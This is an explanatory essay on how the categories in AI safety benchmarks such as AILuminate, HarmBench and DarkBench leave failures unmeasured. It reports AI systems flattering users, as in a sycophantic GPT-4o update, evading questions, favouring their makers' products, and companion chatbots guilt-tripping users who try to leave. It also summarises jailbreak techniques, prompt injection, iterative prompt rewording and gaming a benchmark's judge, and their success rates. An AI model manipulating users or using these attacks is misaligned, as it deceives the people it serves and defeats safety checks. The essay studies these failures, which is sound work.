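# How the categories in AI safety benchmarks create blind spots in measured robustness

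## What does a safety benchmark's list of categories do to its score?

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI system does things its makers, users or regulators don't want it to do. Most benchmarks put the same requests to many language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and give each model a score or a grade. Developers can check the results before releasing a model, and companies can check them before buying one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of these benchmarks.

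The designers of a safety benchmark draw up a taxonomy, a set of categories for the possible failures. They write or collect test cases for each category and set a rule for deciding whether a response counts as a failure. Then they average the verdicts into one score.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 categories of hazard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Another five are nonphysical: hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, infringement of intellectual property, and nonviolent crimes. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (on health or the law, for instance), count as hazards only in some contexts. The official test set has 1,000 requests for each hazard, and MLCommons keeps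 it secret so that developers cannot tune their models to it. A panel of language models labels each response according to whether it violates a written policy. The score is the percentage of responses that do, which MLCommons converts into one of five grades. A system earns "Excellent" only at 0.1% or below. The other four grades depend on how its score compares with that of a reference system, the weaker of the two best small, openly available models.

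### Harms, attacks and defences

A taxonomy can sort failures by harm category, a class of bad outcome such as fraud or harassment, or by attack technique, a way of causing a failure whatever the outcome. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) keep the two apart because an attacker can pursue one harm with many techniques and use the same technique for any harm. They study jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give help it would normally refuse. They chose 264 plain requests, 24 for each of 11 AILuminate hazards, reworked them with known jailbreak techniques such as role-play and encoding, and sent both versions to eight models. The models gave unsafe responses to the plain requests 11.08% of the time and to the reworked ones 18.65% of the time.

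That second figure is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under the benchmark's scoring rule. Such rates come from red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail so that developers can fix the flaws this exposes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red teaming traditionally produced examples of what could go wrong, and that researchers increasingly use it to calculate rates and rank systems by them.

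Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving safely under attack. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) measures it as 1 minus the attack success rate. Maple and colleagues also report how much attacks change the failure rate from its level on plain requests, and the two measures can give different results. Under attack, their models failed about equally often on violent crimes (16.67%) and sexual content (17.67%). But the attacks raised the rate for violent crimes by 15.11 percentage points and lowered the rate for sexual content, where the models already failed often on plain requests, by 2.64 points.

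In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who plants an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the agent from its user's task. An agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by sending messages, running code or making payments. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) stress in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that an agent can act on a planted instruction immediately. A dark pattern, which needs no outside attacker, is a design or behaviour that steers users towards choices against their own interests, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel.

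Many developers add a safety classifier (also called a guardrail or guard model), a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Classifiers are also used in testing, and MLCommons considered several for the panel of models that judges responses in AILuminate. MLCommons does not disclose which models it chose, because a developer with a copy of the panel could use it as a filter and get a perfect score even if the system was not perfectly safe.

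### The score as a weighted mean

Write f₁ for the share of test cases that a system fails in category 1, f₂ for category 2, and so on up to category k. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the weights of the categories, which add up to 1. The benchmark's score is then

S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

A category's weight in the score depends on how the designers average the results. AILuminate pools all responses, so each category's weight is proportional to its number of test cases. With 1,000 requests for each of its 12 hazards, every hazard has a weight of 1/12. Designers can instead compute a rate for each group and average the rates, which gives a group of fifty cases the same weight as a group of five thousand. *Gate AI* (2026), a security evaluation that draws on many source datasets, reports both averages because the large datasets dominate the pooled one.

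A failure rate depends on the test cases as well as the system. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had classified as political activities forbidden by OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

A category that the designers left out has a weight of zero. The system's failure rate there can be 0% or 100%, and S does not move. MLCommons's own preliminary version is an unusually visible instance: Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, defined 13 hazard categories and wrote tests for seven. Six hazards that the designers themselves had thought worth naming could not affect any system's result. (They warned readers not to use that version to assess safety.)

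A benchmark gives zero weight to the kinds of attack it does not test, so a system's true failure rate can be much higher than its measured one. Suppose a system fails on 2% of the tested attacks, and 20% of the attacks it meets in use are of untested kinds. The tested kinds contribute 0.8 × 2%, or 1.6 percentage points, to its true failure rate. The untested kinds contribute between 0 points, if the system resists all of them, and 20 points, if it fails on all of them. The true rate therefore lies anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%.

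The width of that range equals the untested share. More test cases in the existing categories would make the 2% more precise but leave the range 20 points wide. Even if every leading system scored close to 0%, which researchers call saturation, the range would still run from about 0% to 20%. The calculation also generously assumes that real attacks of the tested kinds come in the same proportions as the test cases and succeed equally often.

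Knowing how the failure rate on untested kinds of attack relates to the rate on tested ones would narrow the range. The true rate is 2% if untested attacks succeed as often as tested ones, and 3.6% if they succeed five times as often. The 20% is also a guess, because nobody can count attacks of a kind that nobody has thought to look for.

The weights of the included categories also affect the score. Suppose a benchmark has ten equally weighted categories, and a model fails 40% of the time in one of them and never in the other nine. Its average failure rate is 4%. If the designers split that one category into three, and the model fails 40% of the time in each, the average across the twelve equally weighted categories rises to 10%, even though the model has not changed. Whether three categories describe the model better than one is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score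 measures what its designers say it measures.

AILuminate's nonviolent crimes category combines six groups of offences into one hazard: personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and computer crimes. If each group were a separate hazard with its own 1,000 requests, the list would have 17 hazards, and these offences would make up 35% of the score instead of 8%.

How much a different list of categories would change the score depends on how unevenly a system fails. In the jailbreak results of Maple and colleagues, the failure rates for the 11 hazards lie within eight points of each other under attack, with nonviolent crimes at 20.45%. Splitting nonviolent crimes into six categories, each with that rate, would raise the average only from 18.65% to 19.21%. The rates in the same experiment vary much more by attack technique. Role-play and templates succeeded 35.7% of the time, and structured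 formats that enclose the request succeeded 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, which mostly alter the surface of a request or try to override the model's instructions directly, succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. An attacker who knows this will choose the techniques that work best, and the average of 18.65% understates the failure rate against that attacker by almost half.

Weighting all categories equally is therefore a substantive choice, as is any alternative. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each category's failure rate by how common the category is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate and toxicity. Hate and toxicity requests were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so estimated exposure to failures is about six times as high for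 that category. Weighting by prevalence alone would give almost no weight to rare but catastrophic harms, such as help with a biological weapon, so Yu and colleagues also want the calculation to include severity. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity.

### Five ways a failure can escape the score

A blind spot is a kind of failure that can occur in use but either cannot lower the benchmark's score or is hidden by the average. It can arise in five ways: the benchmark lacks a category, leaves a combination of categories untested, omits a whole axis, uses a category so broad that its score hides a weakness in one part, or has a scoring rule that cannot register the failure.

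OpenAI's evaluations were missing a category in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model too eager to flatter and agree, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI later wrote that its evaluations before launch "generally looked good", but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

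When a taxonomy has more than one axis, a benchmark can test every category and still leave combinations of them untested. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, sorts unsafe behaviour by 8 sources of risk, 14 modes of failure and 10 kinds of harm, which makes 1,120 combinations. Some of these may never occur, but a designer could include every category on all three lists with only 14 well-chosen test cases. Coverage, the share of a stated space that a benchmark tests, would then be 100% of the categories but 1.25% of the combinations.

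A benchmark that omits a dimension such as language or conversation length has a gap in every hazard category. Version 1.0 of AILuminate tests only single exchanges in English, each with one request and one response. Unsafe responses in Hindi, or after ten turns of conversation, therefore don't lower a model's score on any of the 12 hazards. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks in their review rely on isolated, single-turn interactions.

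The nonviolent crimes category is so broad that fraud, arson and hacking share one failure rate. If hacking makes up a sixth of the category's requests, and a model complies with all of those but refuses everything else on the benchmark, the category's failure rate is 17% and the overall failure rate is 1.4%. Finer categories reveal differences between kinds of request. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns, found attack success rates of at least 79% for categories such as phishing and high-risk medical or financial advice, and as low as 60% for others. Defences that lowered the overall rate had uneven effects across categories.

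Scoring rules also have gaps. AILuminate's policy accepts financial, medical, legal and electoral advice that carries a disclaimer, and it instructs human labellers not to check the advice's accuracy. So wrong and dangerous medical advice can pass if it ends with a suggestion to see a doctor. A rule that only counts failures also treats a vague unsafe response the same as a usable set of instructions. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark with seven broad risk categories, illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe responses (18.27%) but the highest rate of violations that a user could readily act on (13.28%).

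The number of attempts also affects the score. An attack that works 1% of the time will usually fail if the tester tries it once, but over 392 attempts, a number that Chouldechova and colleagues took from a published study, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They put 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses more varied, and for 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a successful attack. The study that supplied the requests scored one response to each and reported 31% for the same model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the change of judge seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

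Sometimes a gap in scoring creates a gap in the categories covered. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks but reported results for eleven, because their automated judge could not properly score the other one. That attack was the only one in its category, content framing and deception, so the average left out the whole category.

### Three meanings of "novel attack"

Developers and buyers care about scores largely because they hope that a system that resists known attacks will resist novel ones. "Novel" can refer to a new harm, a new technique, or a new source or style of the same attack. For a model that reliably refuses to help with fraud, whether asked plainly or through role-play, a new harm would be a kind of wrongdoing that its developers never considered. A new technique would be a request for help with fraud, disguised in a way that nobody had used before. A new source or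 style would be role-play requests for help with fraud, written by people who phrase things differently.

According to Yu and colleagues, 81% of safety benchmarks test only known risks that their designers defined in advance, which leaves out new harms. Maple and colleagues take all their techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so their results cannot show how a system would handle a new technique.

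AILuminate's official test set is less novel than its secrecy suggests. MLCommons draws it at random from the same pool as the practice set it gives developers, and three suppliers wrote nearly all of that pool. A system that does equally well on both sets has probably not just memorised the practice requests, but both sets contain requests from the same suppliers about the same hazards.

Rewording prompts can make them much better at getting past a model's defences. Ghosh and colleagues describe preliminary work by the company PRISM Eval, whose program revises its prompts step by step for this purpose. In fewer than five steps, the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78%.

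Researchers can test separately how a system handles an unfamiliar harm, technique or dataset. They leave all examples of one harm or one technique, or a whole dataset, out of training and then test the system on what they left out. The results may differ, because a system that does well on an unfamiliar dataset may have seen every harm and technique in it during training.

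## How do lists of dark patterns differ, and what did each leave out?

Someone has to define the categories before researchers can hold one out of training. People who study dark patterns have been revising their categories since 2010, first for websites and apps and then for chatbots, and each new list includes something the earlier ones missed.

### Four lists for websites and apps

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and started a public list of types. He drew them from his own career, according to *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026), and took his examples from shopping and travel sites. A "roach motel" is a situation, such as a subscription, that is easy to get into and hard to get out of. In "sneak into basket", a shop adds an item to your order.

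Gray, Kou and colleagues, in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, put the list to work in 2018, when it had 11 types. They collected 118 examples of dubious design, including 45 from social media, 40 from designers' blogs and just four from Brignull's own site, and tried to sort them by his types. Most fitted, but the types were not of the same kind: "disguised ad" describes a sort of content, while "misdirection" is a general strategy. So they regrouped the examples by what the designer seemed to be trying to do, and ended up with five strategies:

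- nagging, which interrupts the user again and again with the same request
- obstruction, which makes a task harder than it needs to be
- sneaking, which hides or delays relevant information
- interface interference, which makes some options more prominent than others
- forced action, which demands an extra step before the user can go on

Nagging had no counterpart among the 11 types. In one example of nagging, the Uber app prompted drivers to keep working towards an arbitrary earnings goal when they tried to stop for the day. But the collection was also biased, because nearly all the examples came from people who had noticed a trick and complained about it. A trick that worked without anyone noticing was unlikely to be included.

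In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) searched for cases that nobody had reported. Their program visited about 11,000 English-language shopping sites, where it found products, put them in the cart and went to the checkout, saving text along the way. Software then grouped similar snippets from some 53,000 product pages, and the researchers read the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those visited, and sorted them into 15 types and seven categories.

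Urgency, scarcity and social proof (claims about what other shoppers are doing) became separate categories. The 2018 study had classified a countdown timer that resets itself as "toying with emotion", a subtype of interface interference. Nagging was no longer a category. The method probably explains much of this, since a program that reads product pages will find many timers and low-stock warnings but won't detect that a pop-up keeps returning over a month. It also can't detect tricks that rely on colour or layout, so Mathur and colleagues call their counts a lower bound.

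They also described each pattern by five characteristics: whether it burdens some choices more than others, works covertly, creates false beliefs, hides information or restricts the options. Researchers can use these characteristics to describe a trick that doesn't have a name yet.

By 2022 regulators had lists too, often with new names for old tricks. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, merged ten lists, five from regulators and five from academics and designers, into one scheme with three levels. It has five broad strategies, 25 middle-level patterns that describe an angle of attack, and 35 low-level patterns tied to particular features of an interface. That makes 65, although the abstract says 64. Nagging returned at the middle level, under forced action. A new strategy, social engineering, took in urgency, social proof and confirmshaming, in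 which a site words the option to decline so that choosing it feels shameful. (Brignull had added confirmshaming to his own list in 2018, as its twelfth type.)

During this work, Brignull expanded his list to 16 types and a European regulator revised its own. The pool of entries grew from 245 to 262, and none of the additions required a new type. This is only weak evidence that the set of types was nearly complete, because the lists had borrowed heavily from one another and mostly described the same kinds of service. To fit in a study of Japanese apps, one of the first studies outside the West, Gray and colleagues needed a new low-level type for language that keeps users from understanding an important function. In *The Dark Patterns Knowledge Stack*, Gray (2026) still describes placing these practices in their social, legal and design contexts as a challenge.

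### DarkBench brings the idea to chatbots

A chatbot's dark patterns are in the text it writes, rather than in an interface such as a checkout page. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench*, a benchmark of 660 prompts in six categories. They wrote a description of each category and some prompts designed to elicit the behaviour, had language models generate more prompts from these examples, then reviewed the results and reworded some. They gave every prompt once to each of 14 models, producing 9,240 responses. Three of the 14 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each judged all of the responses, including their own.

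| Category | What counts | What a typical prompt asks for | Rate, judged by GPT-4o | By Gemini | By Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewording it | Better grammar in a statement of opinion | 79% | 66% | 49% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | Company or emotional support | 77% | 73% | 49% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | An essay in favour of starvation diets | 55% | 50% | 56% |
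| Anthropomorphization | Claiming to be a person or to have a person's feelings | Whether the chatbot is empathetic | 35% | 40% | 18% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | The best chatbot available | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to suit the user's beliefs | Agreement that the Earth may be flat | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| Average | | | 48% | 43% | 32% |

The headline result of dark patterns in 48% of conversations is based only on GPT-4o's ratings. With Claude as the judge, it would have been 32%. Neither figure estimates how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use, because the prompts are meant to provoke the behaviour.

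The model judges differ most on sneaking, the category with the highest rate. Three people also labelled 1,680 of the responses. The judges' agreement with them was between 0.42 and 0.56 for sneaking and at least 0.90 for harmful generation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Whether a reworded sentence has kept its meaning is much more a matter of opinion than whether a model wrote the essay on starvation diets, which is fairly easy to see.

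The table below averages the published rates across each developer's models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Meta's row covers only one model, Llama 3 70B.

| Developer | Sneaking | User retention | Harmful generation | Anthropo-morphization | Brand bias | Sycophancy | Average | Average without harmful generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 79% | 64% | 23% | 10% | 19% | 3% | 33% | 35% |
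| Google | 93% | 84% | 46% | 47% | 32% | 12% | 52% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 80% | 76% | 33% | 52% | 15% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral | 84% | 79% | 86% | 63% | 5% | 28% | 57% | 52% |
| Meta | 90% | 97% | 68% | 60% | 26% | 24% | 61% | 59% |

Anthropic's models had the lowest average rates of dark patterns with all three judge models. But they had higher rates of sneaking than OpenAI's with all three, so the average would have misled a buyer who wanted a chatbot for editing.

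### Which of the six categories are dark patterns?

Kran and colleagues compare their categories with the 16 types in Brignull's 2023 list, and mark four as covered, three as partly covered and nine as not covered. The nine include hidden costs, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and preselected options, which are mostly features of the app around a chatbot rather than of what the chatbot says.

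Three of the six categories have clear counterparts on Brignull's list. Brand bias corresponds to disguised ads, user retention to nagging, and sneaking to the pattern of the same name. Sycophancy partly matches fake social proof, because a chatbot that echoes a user's opinion can make it seem more widely held than it is. Anthropomorphization and harmful generation have no counterpart on the list.

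Some of the categories match only loosely. Sneaking on a website means hiding a charge until the last page, whereas in DarkBench it means changing the opinion in a text while correcting the grammar. Nagging is repeated by definition, and a benchmark that collects one response per prompt can't detect repetition. Kran and colleagues mention that other kinds of product might add nagging, for instance through push notifications.

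Harmful generation is the hardest category to defend as a dark pattern. A dark pattern steers people towards something they didn't want, but a user who asks for an essay praising starvation diets and gets one has received what they wanted. Kran and colleagues include the category because harmful output has no benefits and is always undesirable. That's a good reason to test for it, but it doesn't make the output manipulative. A few of the prompts are less clear-cut. In one, the user asks for a letter explaining why the writer believes suicide is the best solution, and a model that complied could hurt a user who was at risk. Even then, the model would be failing to protect the user rather than steering them.

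Without the harmful generation category, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on DarkBench shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 14, and Google's models fall from second place, just ahead of OpenAI's, to fourth. DarkBench's average therefore partly measures willingness to refuse harmful requests, which general safety benchmarks such as AILuminate already test.

### A category for sycophancy might not have caught GPT-4o

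DarkBench, published in March 2025, had a category for sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o a month later.

But running DarkBench probably wouldn't have given much warning. In its sycophancy prompts, the user invites the model to endorse a conspiracy theory, pseudoscience or a contentious political opinion. A model can refuse all of these and still tell a user that a terrible business plan is brilliant. To detect that kind of flattery, the benchmark needed prompts in which users presented something of their own. Kran and colleagues tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and found sycophancy in 16%, 5% or 3% of its responses, depending on the judge. Across all the models, sycophancy was the rarest of the six patterns, so the results gave readers little reason to make it a top concern.

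### DarkBench+ adds evasion and bad reasoning

Liu, Jing and colleagues, in *DarkBench+*, extended the list in 2026 to 10 categories and 24 subcategories, with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. Brignull had started from examples. Liu and colleagues started from three roles that a chatbot plays, as a source of information, a partner in conversation and an imitation of human thought, and asked how it could abuse each one. This gave them four new categories:

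- asymmetry abuse, where the model exploits a user's admitted ignorance to recommend what suits the developer or a third party
- substantive evasion, where it appears to answer a difficult question while avoiding the point
- credibility hijacking, where it presents its reasoning so as to seem more reliable than it is
- sophistry, where the reasoning itself relies on fallacies or selective evidence

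Liu and colleagues ran the tests for the last two only on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They also added implicit bias as a subcategory of harmful generation. They tested nearly 40 models. Three judge models voted on each response, and human experts checked a sample of about 23%.

Claude Opus 4, the best model overall, did much worse on substantive evasion, one of the new categories, than on the old ones. With reasoning switched on, it averaged about 15% across the six old categories in English, the lowest rate of any model, but its rate for evasion was 36%, close to the average for all models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did somewhat worse than Claude on the old categories, at about 21%, but much better on evasion, at 17% and 21%. GPT-4.1 was only average on the old categories but had the lowest English rate for evasion, 16.5%.

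The rest of the results point to a weak relationship. Across the 41 model versions in the English results, the average on the old six categories has a correlation of about 0.4 with asymmetry abuse and 0.3 with substantive evasion, where 0 means two scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation with evasion drops to about 0.05 without Google's three Gemma 3 models, which did badly on both the old categories and evasion. So a developer could have learned almost nothing from a model's results on the old categories about how often it dodges questions.

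Models also rank differently in the two reasoning categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of sophistry among ten reasoning models (7% in English) but one of the highest rates of credibility hijacking (51%).

Adding Chinese exposed another gap. The average rates are nearly identical, at 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English, but individual models can behave very differently in the two languages. DeepSeek-V3 was sycophantic in 8% of its Chinese responses and 26% of its English ones.

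The scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues excluded responses in which a model refused on content-safety grounds, so a model that refused 90 of 100 harmful requests and complied with the other ten would score 100% for harmful generation instead of 10%. Second, a category can keep its name while what it measures changes. Both benchmarks tested a model listed as Llama 3 70B. Its rate of anthropomorphization was 60% in DarkBench, with GPT-4o as the judge, and 0% in the English half of DarkBench+. The prompts and the judging had changed, so the lower figure doesn't show that the model improved.

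### Where does a guilt trip at goodbye belong?

Companies that market chatbots as companions have an interest in keeping people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular companion apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The second most common was to imply that leaving would hurt the chatbot, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?"

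None of Brignull's 11 types from early 2018 describes the chatbot's line well. A roach motel is easy to get into and hard to leave, but the user can close the app at any moment. Confirmshaming fits better because it works through shame, but it refers to the wording of a choice on a screen, and the chatbot offers no choice.

This trick fits in two places among the five strategies of 2018. One is nagging, which includes a similar trick, Uber's prompt to tired drivers. The other is "toying with emotion", which covers language that evokes a feeling in order to persuade. Mathur and colleagues' scheme would probably classify it as confirmshaming, a type of misdirection, but a program that reads product pages would never find it.

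The 2024 ontology has three categories that could fit the same message, each under a different strategy. Confirmshaming, which relies on shame or guilt, is under social engineering. Emotional or sensory manipulation is under interface interference. Attention capture, which keeps people using a service longer than they otherwise would, is under forced action. Two careful researchers could therefore file the same message under different strategies and get different counts for each strategy.

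DarkBench barely covers this behaviour. Kran and colleagues mark confirmshaming as not covered because, they say, chatbots rarely use that kind of emotional manipulation. This may be true of the general-purpose models they tested, but it's clearly wrong for companion apps. They sensibly suggest that emotional manipulation fits better under user retention, but the prompts in that category come from users who want company. A benchmark could define the category well and still miss the behaviour if none of its prompts come from a user who is trying to leave.

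DarkBench+ keeps user retention and also scores one response per prompt. Its new categories are about information and reasoning, so they don't help.

It isn't clear that guilt is the right name for the appeal in "I exist solely for you." In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell, 0.93 after the "I exist solely for you" line, and 3.60 after a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. Guilt didn't explain any of the increases. Anger explained part of them, as people stayed to object, and curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. A scheme that sorts these messages by the emotion they seem to appeal to would put the "I exist solely for you" line under guilt, even though guilt didn't explain its effect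 in this experiment. Guilt may well matter more after months of daily conversation than after 15 minutes.

### When the agent is the one being steered

An AI agent that shops or books travel for someone meets the same dark patterns the person would have. The model is the victim in this case, and researchers have gone back to the lists made for websites. *SusBench* (2025) took nine common types from existing taxonomies and inserted them into 55 real consumer websites, creating 313 tasks. Most of the 29 human participants didn't notice that the researchers had planted anything. People and the five agents tested were both vulnerable to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and both resisted the more overt patterns.

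Other tests suggest that agents are easier to deceive than people. *Don't Click That* (2026) reports that dark patterns in the DECEPTICON benchmark deceived agents 70% of the time and people 31% of the time. It also reports that in TrickyArena, a set of test websites, a single dark pattern diverted agents from their tasks in 41% of cases, and that stronger agents were more susceptible.

TrickyArena comes from *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), which tested six agents. Most became more susceptible to dark patterns when they could see the page as well as read its code. Increasingly specific instructions to avoid dark patterns reduced the agents' susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

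Brignull and his successors catalogued tricks that work on people, so a benchmark built from their lists won't include a trick that fools only software. It may also miss deception that isn't part of the interface, such as a misleading chart. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) gives agents pairs of tasks with the same buttons, steps and scoring rule, but with an honest chart in one version and a misleading chart in the other, so the test can show whether the chart changes what the agent does. An agent that ignores every preselected box and countdown timer in the other benchmarks could still buy the wrong product because a chart's axis didn't start at zero.

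## Where do the harm categories in red-teaming datasets come from?

A red-teaming dataset is a collection of requests meant to draw harmful answers out of a model. Some designers have created their harm categories by sorting attacks that people had already made. Others have used the rules that AI companies set for their customers, agreed on a list in a committee, or compiled one from laws. Each source tends to leave out some harms. Discrimination, for example, was one of the most common subjects in an early collection of attacks, yet several later lists omit it.

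### Sorting what crowdworkers tried

Anthropic collected the attacks in its red-teaming dataset before sorting them into categories. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), researchers paid 324 US crowdworkers to talk to a chatbot and try to "make the AI behave badly". The workers chose their own topics and made 38,961 attempts. The researchers then drew up 20 tags, using earlier lists of harms, industry guidelines for moderating content and the 100 most harmful conversations. Reviewers assigned up to two tags to each of 1,000 conversations, about 3% of the dataset.

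The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, nonviolent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying and harassment. "Other" was also common, so the named tags did not cover a good part of what people had tried.

The dataset also reflects who wrote the attacks and how Anthropic paid them. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template to request insults about one target after another, which probably inflated the count for offensive language.

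Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts in the dataset to get malicious code, even though the models' training data included code. Copyright is missing too, although the experts who tested OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had a category for it. Anthropic staff got harmful answers by asking the model to play a malevolent character, but they did not find this kind of attack in the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a prepared list with open-ended attacks, because people may find things the list doesn't cover.

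### HarmBench starts from company policies

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) began *HarmBench* by having GPT-4 condense the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several of the researchers used this summary as a guide while writing harmful requests by hand. HEx-PHI, another benchmark from that period, has 11 categories based largely on the policies of OpenAI and Meta.

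An acceptable use policy lists what customers may not do with a product. Companies have little reason to include what the product might do to customers, so a benchmark based on such a policy is unlikely to test for flattery or favouritism towards the company's own products. Mazeika and colleagues say that HarmBench's categories also roughly follow regulators' concerns and high-profile lawsuits against AI companies, and 100 of its 510 requests ask for copyrighted text.

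HarmBench removed or changed requests that many people would make for good reasons. An encryption function, for instance, can help a security engineer or someone building ransomware. These changes make failures easier to interpret, since hardly anyone would want a model to comply with the requests that remain. But models also have to handle ambiguous requests in everyday use, and HarmBench provides very little evidence of how well they do.

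HarmBench sorts every request twice. One scheme goes by the subject of the harm and has seven categories:

- cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion
- chemical and biological weapons, and drugs
- copyright violations
- misinformation and disinformation
- harassment and bullying
- illegal activities
- general harm

HarmBench's other scheme sorts requests by form. The 200 standard requests are short and self-contained. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 contextual requests come with a passage of background, and 110 come with an image. One contextual request includes a profile of an invented voter and asks for an email that would convince her of election fraud. Contextual requests are harder to answer with a search engine. One of the researchers searched Google for 20 random requests from each of several datasets and found answers to half of those from AdvBench, an older dataset, but to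 none of HarmBench's contextual requests.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods and tested 33 models. On average, the attack success rate was fairly similar across the seven subjects but considerably higher for contextual requests. Sorting by subject alone would have hidden this weakness. The averages by subject also hide substantial differences between models in which subjects they handled badly.

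The copyright group is the same in both schemes, and its low attack success rate comes partly from a stricter scoring rule. A model fails a copyright request only if it reproduces the protected text, whereas it fails any other request if it clearly tries to comply, even if its answer is wrong. Neither scheme sorts requests by attack technique, and it would take a statistical test to show whether the seven subjects match the ways models differ.

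### MLCommons agrees on a list

Vidgen and colleagues describe how a small group drafted the MLCommons hazard list for version 0.5 in meetings over ten weeks, with comments from a larger working group. The drafters interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies. They prioritized hazards that are crimes almost everywhere or that pose heightened risks to society or individuals.

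Six of the 13 hazards on that list had no tests: specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content. Version 1.0 tests these subjects too, but it has 12 hazards because elections became part of specialised advice.

That merger narrowed what the benchmark tests. Vidgen and colleagues had listed election misinformation as an example of a heightened risk to society. In version 1.0, the election rule covers advice, such as when and where to vote. A false but persuasive story about stuffed ballot boxes contains no advice, so it fits the category poorly, and none of the other 11 hazards covers disinformation in general.

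Discrimination is missing for a different reason. MLCommons says on its website that the benchmark excludes hazards such as bias, which need a longer context or repeated interactions, because each test is a single exchange. The scoring method adds to the problem because AILuminate judges each response separately, while discrimination is often a difference between responses. If a model recommends one applicant for a job and politely turns down another who differs only in name, neither response breaks a rule on its own.

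Researchers test for bias, usually by comparing a model's answers to many near-identical prompts. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and classified 33 as bias tests. One of them, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people into roughly 460,000 test cases. The results of bias tests don't fit easily into a score that counts bad responses one at a time.

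Ghosh and colleagues report that the working group chose hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers, and contributors included employees of Google and Meta, which make the kind of models the benchmark grades. The group aimed for a minimum standard that everyone could accept, and expected some companies to be stricter. A hazard that is contentious or awkward to score is less likely to be included in a list made this way.

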